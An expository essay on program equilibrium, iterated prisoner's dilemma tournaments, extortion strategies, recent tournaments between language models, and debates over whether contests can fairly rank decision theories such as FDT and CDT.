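Partial visibility is sometimes enough for cooperation. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) describes two firms that could each gain a little by suing the other. Each must discuss its plans with its board, and believes there is a small chance that a decision to sue would leak and the other firm would sue in return. If the damage from being sued is large enough, neither sues. In the running example, suppose a player expects her opponent to cooperate unless he learns that she will defect. If the chance of a leak is x,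 defecting brings her 6 − 5x on average, so she should cooperate if x is above 1/5.

When the agents are programs, their designers can make everything about them visible. In an example from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied equilibria of such games, which he called program equilibria. The simplest uses a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 5. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects.

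This is the two-player form of the CliqueBot in orthonormal's contest, and it too cooperates only with copies of itself. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each proposed such a program in the 1980s. Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee used a formula from mathematical logic, so their programs would have defected against each other.

Writing a program that cooperates with a wider range of opponents is not easy. A program could run its opponent's code to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes. If each program instead follows the rule of copying the other's move, the rule doesn't determine whether both cooperate or both defect.

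LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

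Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, since each program's move depends on a proof about the other's, but it follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If the axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", they can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional claim, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs don't have to share any code, so a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written as a logical formula.

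FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 5 where it could have had 6. LaVictoire and his co-authors therefore built PrudentBot, which has an extra condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and also, using slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With the payoffs from the running example, each program gets the following:

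| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may look mean, by comparing it to ignoring the interests of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, and nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return.

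A designer who expects to face FairBot or PrudentBot can get at most 5, and can do so by sending either program. Neither program ever finishes a match behind its opponent, so Ruth could find nothing wrong with their scores. In Gauthier's terms, m is 1 and e is 0. Omega's AIs don't have this protection in Dai's game, because they can read the entrant's code but don't know whether they are facing the entrant.

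Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. It cooperates immediately with a probability of 1%, and otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain eventually ends and both programs cooperate. A program that always defected against it would average only 1.05 in the running example.

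Letting programs read each other's code doesn't determine who moves first in games like Slepnev's. If one designer sends a program that writes 9 regardless of the other program's code, the other designer can do no better than send a program that writes 1 in reply. The prisoner's dilemma is easier, because FairBot's designer has nothing to gain by cooperating with a defector.

LaVictoire and his co-authors also warned against reading too much into their theorems. The proofs may take impractically long to find, code is rarely available in a form that everyone can trust, and people can't read each other's minds nearly as well as programs can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a case where the code, at least, would be available, because open-source AI systems manage two charitable funds. Each fund would rather spend its last $10,000 on its own town's streets, but both would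 prefer all the money going to fight global warming over all of it going to streets. Their programs would probably differ, since each would contain code for its own causes, so the funds would need something more flexible than CliqueBot.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium assumes the designers are rational and leaves open how an agent should reason for itself. A designer who follows CDT has good reason to send PrudentBot, because the opponent's program will read its code and cooperate. Ruth could also send PrudentBot without changing her mind about Alice.

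## Do tournaments reward high scores or beating opponents?

Players can make cooperation conditional by reading an opponent's code or, if they meet repeatedly, by responding to what the opponent has already done. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players choose privately and then see both moves. A player's score is the sum of its payoffs over the match. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The running example's payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 meet this condition.

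The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It gives even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate, because the agent's current move causes its opponent's next one. Suppose each round has a chance w of being followed by another. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates expects 5/(1 − w) points, and one who always defects expects 6 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is better when w is above 1/5.

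If the players know which round is the last, the opponent can't retaliate against a defection in that round. In a ten-round match against tit for tat, a player who cooperates nine times and then defects gets 51 points instead of 50. Two CDT agents who each expect the other to reason this way will both defect in round ten. Cooperating in round nine then can't earn cooperation in round ten, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

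### Why tit for tat never finishes ahead

In a round where both players make the same move, they get the same payoff. When their moves differ, the defector scores T − S more than the other player. So the player who defects more often over the match finishes ahead, by T − S for each extra defection.

Tit for tat copies each of its opponent's defections one round later and never defects otherwise. It therefore defects exactly as often as its opponent, unless the opponent defects in the last round, when there is no round left to respond. With the running payoffs, tit for tat either ties or finishes 6 points behind, however long the match is.

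Ruth would expect a strategy like that to do badly in a tournament, but Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described two that such a strategy, tit for tat, won. For the first, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and told them the goal was to collect as many points as possible. He received 14 and added one that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to even out luck. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, which was the shortest program. Axelrod reported that it averaged about 504 points a match, where mutual cooperation in every round would have earned 600 and mutual defection 200.

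Axelrod sent a full analysis of the first tournament to everyone who wanted to enter a second, and he received 62 programs. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again. Programs that never defected first took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen.

JOSS, a program in the first tournament, shows how trying to get ahead could backfire. It played like tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When it did this to tit for tat, the two began to take turns defecting. JOSS's next unprovoked defection came in the same round as one of tit for tat's retaliations, and both programs then defected for the rest of the match. JOSS could finish such a match a few points ahead, but it did the same with one partner after another and kept missing out on the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation would have earned it.

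### The same results under two scoring rules

The effect of the scoring rule is easy to see in a smaller tournament with two tit-for-tat players and two players who always defect. Each player plays ten rounds against each of the other three, with the payoffs from the running example.

| Player | Against a tit-for-tat player | Against a defector | Total | Matches won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
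| Each tit-for-tat player | 50 | 9 | 68 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Each defector | 15 | 10 | 40 | 2, 1, 0 |

The tit-for-tat players come first on total points and last on matches won. If the organizer counted matches instead of points, the other side would win the prize without any change in play.

Tit for tat's lead in points depends on the length of the matches. With n rounds per match, each tit-for-tat player totals 7n − 2 points and each defector 3n + 10, so they tie at three rounds and the defectors lead in shorter matches. When matches last one round, tit for tat always cooperates, and each defector totals 13 points to each tit-for-tat player's 5.

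The result also depends on who else is playing. One tit-for-tat player among three defectors would total 27 points, while each defector would total 35. But in a large population playing ten-round matches, tit for tat averages more than constant defection once it makes up more than 1/36 of the players. Above that share, a single newcomer would also earn more by playing tit for tat than by defecting, with everyone else's strategy held fixed. Owen could not say this about the one-shot games, where the same-seat comparison always favoured the defector.

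Axelrod also ran many tournaments in sequence, with each program's score determining how common it would be in the next. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that defected first, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, it had fewer programs to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit for tat was by then the most common program and still growing fastest.

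Tit for tat is not the best strategy in every setting. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second.

### Extortion

Constant defectors win matches but give their opponents no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that finish ahead and do give such a reason. Whatever the opponent does, a player using one of them can guarantee that, on average over a long match,

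own payoff − P = x × (opponent's payoff − P).

The player chooses x, the ratio of their own gain over mutual defection to their opponent's. Tit for tat is a case where x is 1, so both players average the same score. A player who sets x above 1 is an extortioner and gains x times as much as the opponent. The ratio is the same however much of the match the opponent can remember.

With the running payoffs, an extortioner can get x = 3 by a simple rule. It defects whenever its opponent has just defected, and cooperates half the time when its opponent has just cooperated. To see why this works, notice that these payoffs amount to 1 point each, plus 5 for a player whose opponent cooperates, minus 1 for a player who cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in a share b of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in b/2 of them. Their averages are then

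extortioner: 1 + 5b − b/2 = 1 + 4.5b

opponent: 1 + 5b/2 − b = 1 + 1.5b.

The opponent's average rises with b, so an opponent that wants only points should cooperate every time. It then averages 2.5, compared with 1 if it always defected. The extortioner averages 5.5, more than the 5 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of opponent. One kind only adjusts its play to raise its own score, so the extortioner can leave its strategy running unattended. The other kind realizes that the extortioner might change strategy. It can refuse to cooperate, lowering its own score, until the extortioner offers a better split, as in the ultimatum game.

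Here a dislike of being behind could be useful. Suppose an opponent's utility is its own payoff minus k times the extortioner's. Each act of cooperation then changes its utility by 1.5 − 4.5k, so it will refuse to cooperate if k is above 1/3. An extortioner who knows this has to lower x to get anything. As with the competitive firm, the preference helps only if the rival can see it and adapt to it.

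In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, the writer William Poundstone concluded that cleverness and unfairness "triumph after all". Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who study evolutionary games, replied that a successful strategy becomes more common and so meets itself more often. If two players each insist on twice the other's gain, neither gains anything.

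### What happens to extortioners in a population

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested this objection by matching Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, against a relative of the extortion strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this relative holds its opponent's average at 2. Pavlov lost every match, averaging 2 against about 2.45. But two Pavlov players average 3 against each other, while two copies of the other strategy average 2, so Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mix. Extortioners do even worse against each other, averaging only 1.

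Adami and Hintze found an exception for players who can recognize their own kind and cooperate with them. These players could drive out constant defectors if they started as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learned to recognize and cooperate with each other, the players had to start as more than 69%.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked at the opposite of extortion. A generous player enforces

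R − own payoff = y × (R − opponent's payoff),

with y above 1. If anything goes wrong with mutual cooperation, the generous player loses more by it than the opponent does. With the running payoffs, a player who always cooperates after cooperation, and one time in five after a defection, has a y of 1.4. The table gives long-run averages per round for this player and three others. The extortioner is the one with x = 3.

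| Player | Against a defector | Against an extortioner | Against tit for tat | Against a generous player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Generous player | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.08 |

The generous player scores 0.8 to the defector's 2 and 1.5 to the extortioner's 2.5, and it never beats anyone. It still has the highest average because it earns 1.5 against the extortioner, whereas tit for tat and the extortioner end up defecting against each other forever.

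Stewart and Plotkin proved that selection can't favour replacing a generous strategy with any other as long as y is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. The limit is about 1.97 in a population of 100. In a population of two it is 1, which rules out generosity, as expected when selection acts only on a player's lead over its opponent. The proof assumes endlessly repeated games and weak selection, meaning payoffs have only a small effect on who reproduces. In simulations of 100 players that began with extortion, generous strategies took over.

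### Large tournaments and human players

Both of those papers concern populations of fairly simple strategies. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores and wins from a tournament of 204 strategies, many of them much more complicated. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won |
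|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| ZD-GTFT-2 (generous) | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| ZD-Extort-2 (extortionate) | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

Constant defection won 93% of its matches but came second to last in score. Tit for tat, which never outscores its opponent in a match, came only 69th, so never getting ahead isn't the best way to score either. The top strategies, which researchers had trained to maximize their scores, cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones.

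*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reached a similar view from 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. No strategy did best in all conditions. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious, meaning that they shouldn't try to outscore their opponents. The paper changed this to being "a little bit envious". Envy may be the wrong word, because the paper ranked strategies by average score, not by wins, and a player with no interest in its rivals' scores would also take points from an opponent who never retaliates.

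People don't always give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every volunteer they played but earned less than the generous opponents, because the volunteers did not fully cooperate with them. Holding back cost the volunteers money, but it cost the extortioners more, and at x = 3 it would cost them three times as much.

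*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result. Its subjects gradually gave in, and half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. So extortion's success against people seems to depend on how long they resist.

The prize also affects how people play. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had people play both roles and paid a cash bonus to whoever finished ahead. With the bonus, the extortioners refused to soften when their partners resisted, and the partners had to give in. Such a bonus gives even a player who cares only about money a reason to care about finishing ahead.

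### Partners and rivals

In 2018 Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak sorted strategies for the repeated game into partners and rivals. Partners cooperate fully with each other, and no opponent can average more than R against them. Rivals never average less than their opponents. The generous player in the table of four is a partner, while the extortioner and the defector are rivals.

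If nobody makes a mistake, tit for tat can finish 6 points behind its opponent, but over a long match this hardly affects its average score. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, however, they take turns defecting from then on and average 3 points per round each instead of 5.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes strategies that are both partners and rivals even when players make mistakes. A supercomputer search found them among strategies that respond to the last three rounds. One, called CAPRI, follows five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for its own mistakes, punish the other player's defections, take any chance to restore cooperation, and otherwise defect. In simulations, it displaced other strategies under a wide range of conditions.

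A strategy like CAPRI would satisfy both Ruth and Owen, since it scores well among its own kind and no opponent beats it over a long match. Such a strategy is useful when a player doesn't know the population's size, because large populations tend to favour partners and small ones tend to favour rivals. According to *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023), dividing a population into groups favours strategies that are both partners and rivals.

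### The 2004 anniversary tournament

Scoring a tournament by points doesn't stop entrants from caring about rank. In 2004 researchers held a competition for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on his tournaments. A team from the University of Southampton entered about 60 programs that played a set sequence of opening moves to recognize each other. Once two of them had done so, one kept cooperating while the other kept defecting and collected the highest payoff. Against opponents from outside the team, the programs defected to hold down their opponents' scores. Southampton programs took the top three places, and many of those that had kept cooperating with their teammates finished near the bottom.

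With the running payoffs, a pair like this earns a total of 6 points a round, but would earn 10 if both programs cooperated. A team that wanted the largest total would therefore have had its programs cooperate with each other, as CliqueBots do. The Southampton team gave up those points because the prize went to the best single program.

Strategies can also come to recognize their own kind without being designed to. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to spread through populations or to resist newcomers. The strategies that spread best had been trained only to maximize their total payoff, while those that resisted best used their opening moves as a handshake, which some had developed during training.

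### Tournaments between language models

Recent tournaments between language models have measured success in several ways. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which played 1,000-round matches for points. The points also determined which strategies spread in a simulated population. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applied this design to models from four Chinese companies, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models.

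In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, aggressive strategies scored 45% to 93% as much as cooperative ones on average, depending on the model and the prompt, but they rarely lost badly to cooperative strategies in direct play. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.079 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.074. The cooperative strategies scored far more overall because they averaged 3 points a round with each other.

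Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of twelve agents until only one attitude was left, and survival depended on the starting mix. When all three attitudes started with four agents each and nobody made errors, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with a third by chance. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves were errors, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% by chance. Another team has found that newer models make outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents that copy successful behaviour, and it isn't clear why the two results differ.

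In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose each move themselves, in populations of 24 that also included classic strategies. They told the models to maximize their total scores, but after each phase, the number of players using each strategy rose or fell according to how its average score compared with the others'.

In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase. Their average scores were close, at 2.207 and 2.171 points a move. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this to show that relative performance was what counted.

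However, GPT-4o mini's average comes only from the early phases, when there were still cooperators to play with, while Gemini later played mostly against defectors. GPT-4o mini also chose badly for the goal it had been given. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, continued cooperation is the best response to tit for tat only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, and here it was 25%. GPT-4o mini survived in the tournaments where that chance was 75% or 90%.

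Other contests count wins or have groups compete. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports how many matches models won and by how much. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), models played repeatedly while their groups competed, and this combination kept two of the three models cooperating. A player that wants its group to beat another has a reason to cooperate with its teammates.

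*Skill Issue* (2026) includes a ten-round match in which two models can exchange messages before each move, and the model with the higher total at the end wins. Ruth's way of keeping score is right for this match because the goal is to finish ahead. Tit for tat could never win it. Two models that cooperated throughout would tie at 30 points each, which under these rules is no better than tying at 10 by defecting throughout.

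## Can any contest rank decision theories fairly?

A contest's organizer must decide how to measure success, who the opponents are, and what the opponents can know about the players. Each decision can change the players' ranking. Suppose each of the five programs from the source-code game plays one match against every program on the list, including a copy of itself.

| Program | Total points | Total lead over opponents | Points per match in a field of CliqueBots |
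|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10 | −18 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 10 | +6 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 14 | +6 | 5 |
| FairBot | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 18 | +6 | 1 |

PrudentBot scores the most points. If the organizer counts leads instead, as Ruth would, DefectBot ties for first with only 10 points. If all the opponents are CliqueBots, CliqueBot comes first and PrudentBot does no better than DefectBot.

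What the opponents can respond to matters just as much. In Dai's large population, defectors finish ahead of the correlated agents when nobody can tell which agents are which, and behind them when everyone can.

### Why no strategy wins against every field

A commenter on orthonormal's 2011 contest gave a short proof that no strategy can come first in every field. The proof uses two programs, CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB, each of which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With the running payoffs, CliqueBotA gets 5 points a match in a field of CliqueBotAs. Any other program gets at most 1 there, because all its opponents defect. CliqueBotB has the same advantage in a field of CliqueBotBs. No program can be an exact copy of both, so none can come first in both fields.

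Some fields have no best strategy. The same commenter imagined an opponent that finds the largest number in a player's code and cooperates if that number exceeds a random one. If it cooperates with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ when the largest number is n, a defector averages 6 − 5/2ⁿ points, which is 3.5 when n is 1 and about 5.995 when n is 10. A program could always do better by containing a larger number.

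These opponents respond to how a player's code is written, regardless of the move the player makes. A defender of a decision theory can reasonably say that losing to them has nothing to do with making bad decisions.

### Problems that reward choices

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, since Omega could give a million dollars only to followers of EDT. So they limit their claim for FDT to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why an agent takes one box. They say FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, and that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem where a rival does better. But they admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

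In 2012 the LessWrong contributor drnickbone described two problems that seem fair but that TDT agents lose. In one, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only box B. Omega then makes the same offer to a real agent. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took only box B, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Omega doesn't check which theory the real agent follows, so any agent that takes both boxes gets the extra $1,000. If box A held almost $1,000,000, the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

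In drnickbone's other problem, the agent may take one of ten boxes. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the million. All the boxes then tie, so the million is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%.

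Commenters pointed out that Omega could do this to followers of any theory by simulating one of them. One suggested labelling half of all TDT agents A and the other half B, with the As always taking box 1 and the Bs always taking box 2. An agent would then win whenever Omega had simulated the other kind, or half the time. But agents who can prove that their choices aren't linked will stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and Omega could still design a problem against either kind.

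A later proof, using the logic behind FairBot, made drnickbone's result precise. In the proof, a problem is fair if agents who make the same choices always get the same outcomes. No theory of the kind the proof covers, including a version of UDT, does best on every fair problem.

### Fair by whose standard?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objected that theories disagree about what it means for an outcome to depend on an agent's behaviour. A CDT theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. A defender of TDT can make a similar complaint about drnickbone's two-box problem. If a TDT agent's procedure led it to take both boxes, the simulated agent would also have taken both, and the real agent would get only $1,000, while a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 for the same choice.

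The table below applies both ways of counting to four problems. It asks whether agents who make the same choice get the same payoff.

| Problem | With everything the act doesn't cause held fixed | If copies and predictions vary with the agent's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes for agents facing the same contents, otherwise no | Yes |
| drnickbone's two-box problem | Yes | No |
| Dai's large population | Yes | No |
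| Omega pays only CDT agents | No | No |

Defenders of each theory can call a problem unfair when its followers do worse, so appealing to fairness won't persuade anyone who disagrees about what counts as dependence.

The right-hand column also assumes that we can tell when two processes run the same procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same procedure if the foreign calculator's users take the minus sign to mean "positive", but different procedures if they read it as we do.

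*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) proposes a version of FDT that doesn't need to settle this. The agent starts with the choice CDT recommends. It then looks for links between its own decisions and events elsewhere, tests them as a programmer might test whether two programs do the same job, and acts on a link only if doing so raises its expected utility. This version is more practical than the original theory, but two agents in the same problem can rightly choose differently because one is better at finding links.

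### Opponents who care about reasons

Requiring fairness also excludes some sensible opponents. FairBot, however, meets the requirement against the five programs, since every program that cooperates with it gets 5 and every one that defects gets 1.

PrudentBot doesn't meet the fairness requirement. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with it, but CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 5, because PrudentBot also checks how each would treat a defector. The outcome depends on how the programs would behave in a different game. Similarly, Omega's AIs in Dai's game can treat a CDT entrant differently from a TDT entrant that plans to defect. A contest that allows only fair problems can't test how well an agent deals with opponents whose response depends on why it cooperates.

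### Do unfair problems cancel out?

The dispute over fairness resumed in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* that FDT doesn't always get its followers the most utility. For instance, a government could torture everyone who believed in FDT. A commenter replied that one can invent a world that punishes followers of any theory.

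Bentham's Bulldog also proposed Newcomb's Revenge, in which a predictor called Omicron offers the same boxes as Omega but puts the million in box B only for agents who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) responds with rules for a fair contest. Agents must know in advance what simulations of them might exist, and predictors may simulate what agents do but may not see which theory they follow. An FDT agent that knew Omicron might be simulating its answer to Newcomb's problem would take both boxes in that problem and get $1,001,000 from Omicron.

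If the contest drops these rules, Newcomb's Revenge has a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, which rewards agents who would take one box in the ordinary problem.

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology have equal weight, the two theories earn the same total from the pair, and only the fair problem affects their ranking. But equal weighting assumes that an agent is equally likely to meet either predictor. Adding a reversed version also doesn't even out the totals for drnickbone's two-box problem. If Omega instead simulates a CDT agent, which takes both boxes, box B is empty and everyone gets at most $1,000. TDT agents therefore don't win back the $1,000 they lost in the original.

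A different difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that the rules may give CDT agents a reason to take one box. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and cares only about how much the real agent gets. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to provide the million. A 50% chance of causing this is worth $500,000 on average, while a 50% chance of giving up the real agent's $1,000 costs $500. Both theories would then recommend taking one box, and Newcomb's problem could not rank them.

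Another comment points out that problems can't always be scored separately. Suppose an FDT agent can't tell whether it is facing a small Newcomb problem worth $1,000 or is in a simulation that decides whether it gets a billion dollars for taking both boxes. If it cares equally about both cases, it takes both boxes, though it would take only one if the small problem were the only possibility. The organizer therefore has to specify the whole set of problems, and how much each counts, before anyone can say what FDT recommends in any of them.

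### What a contest can still show

A contest can rank agents for a stated population of opponents. If a share x of the opponents are CliqueBots and the rest are FairBots, PrudentBot averages 5 − 4x and CliqueBot averages 1 + 4x, so PrudentBot does better when fewer than half are CliqueBots. One commenter on drnickbone's problems thought it more important to find out which problems agents will actually face than to define fairness. Since we may learn more about which problems those are, the commenter advised against letting one fixed theory determine all our future decisions.

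A contest can also rule out dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Among the five programs, PrudentBot dominates CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, but not CliqueBot. A designer who expects only these five opponents can therefore reject the three dominated programs without knowing how common each opponent is. This conclusion too depends on the list of opponents, since adding a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot would give the designer a reason to reconsider CooperateBot.

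Dominance is less helpful for choosing between acts. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, which act dominates in Newcomb's problem depends on whether we hold the prediction fixed. The designer avoids this dispute because both sides agree that submitting a program causes the opponents to respond to it.

### Rival standards of success

Even with the population fixed, people disagree about what it means to do well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens to release information that would cost an agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays her $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of agents who would refuse.

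A CDT agent pays, because once it has received the threat, paying costs less than refusing. The blackmailer foresees this and always threatens it, so it always loses $1,000. An FDT agent refuses, so she usually doesn't threaten it, and it loses only $900 on average. But if she threatens it by mistake, it loses the full $1 million.

| What the comparison covers | Agents who pay lose | Agents who refuse lose |
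|---|---|---|
| Only agents who have received the threat | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All agents, on average | $1,000 | $900 |

The agent should pay if success means getting the most for itself from its current position, but refuse if success means doing best on average over all the positions it might have occupied. In a reply to MacAskill, the researcher Abram Demski said that UDT meets the second standard. UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it started with. Refusing is not always best under this standard. If the blackmailer made her mistake more than 0.1% of the time, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average, and an FDT agent would pay.

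In a LessWrong discussion of what "winning" means, a commenter suggested a different standard, that a good theory would exploit everyone it could and achieve mutual cooperation with as many of the others as possible. PrudentBot roughly does this, since it exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot. Bob also does well by this standard, because he can exploit all his TDT neighbours. Alice can't exploit them, so whether an agent is exploitable depends on who is trying to exploit it.

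### A good kind of agent or a good choice?

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents might do better than selfish CDT agents over a lifetime in a world like ours, but he denies that this makes FDT's recommendations correct. Once an agent has received a blackmail threat, it can no longer avoid the threat and does better by paying. FDT agents do better on average partly because they face different choices. In his view, their success is relevant to which agent an engineer should build, and even that depends on the environment, since nobody should build an FDT agent for a world that punishes FDT agents.

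An engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A vengeful CDT agent would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cared enough about its twin would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, a k below −0.2 is enough. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

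Schwarz also describes a case where FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he already exists. A commenter objected that the father and every ancestor before him would need the same reason, so the case fails if the link between generations is perfect. Schwarz replied that he meant an imperfect link, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there.

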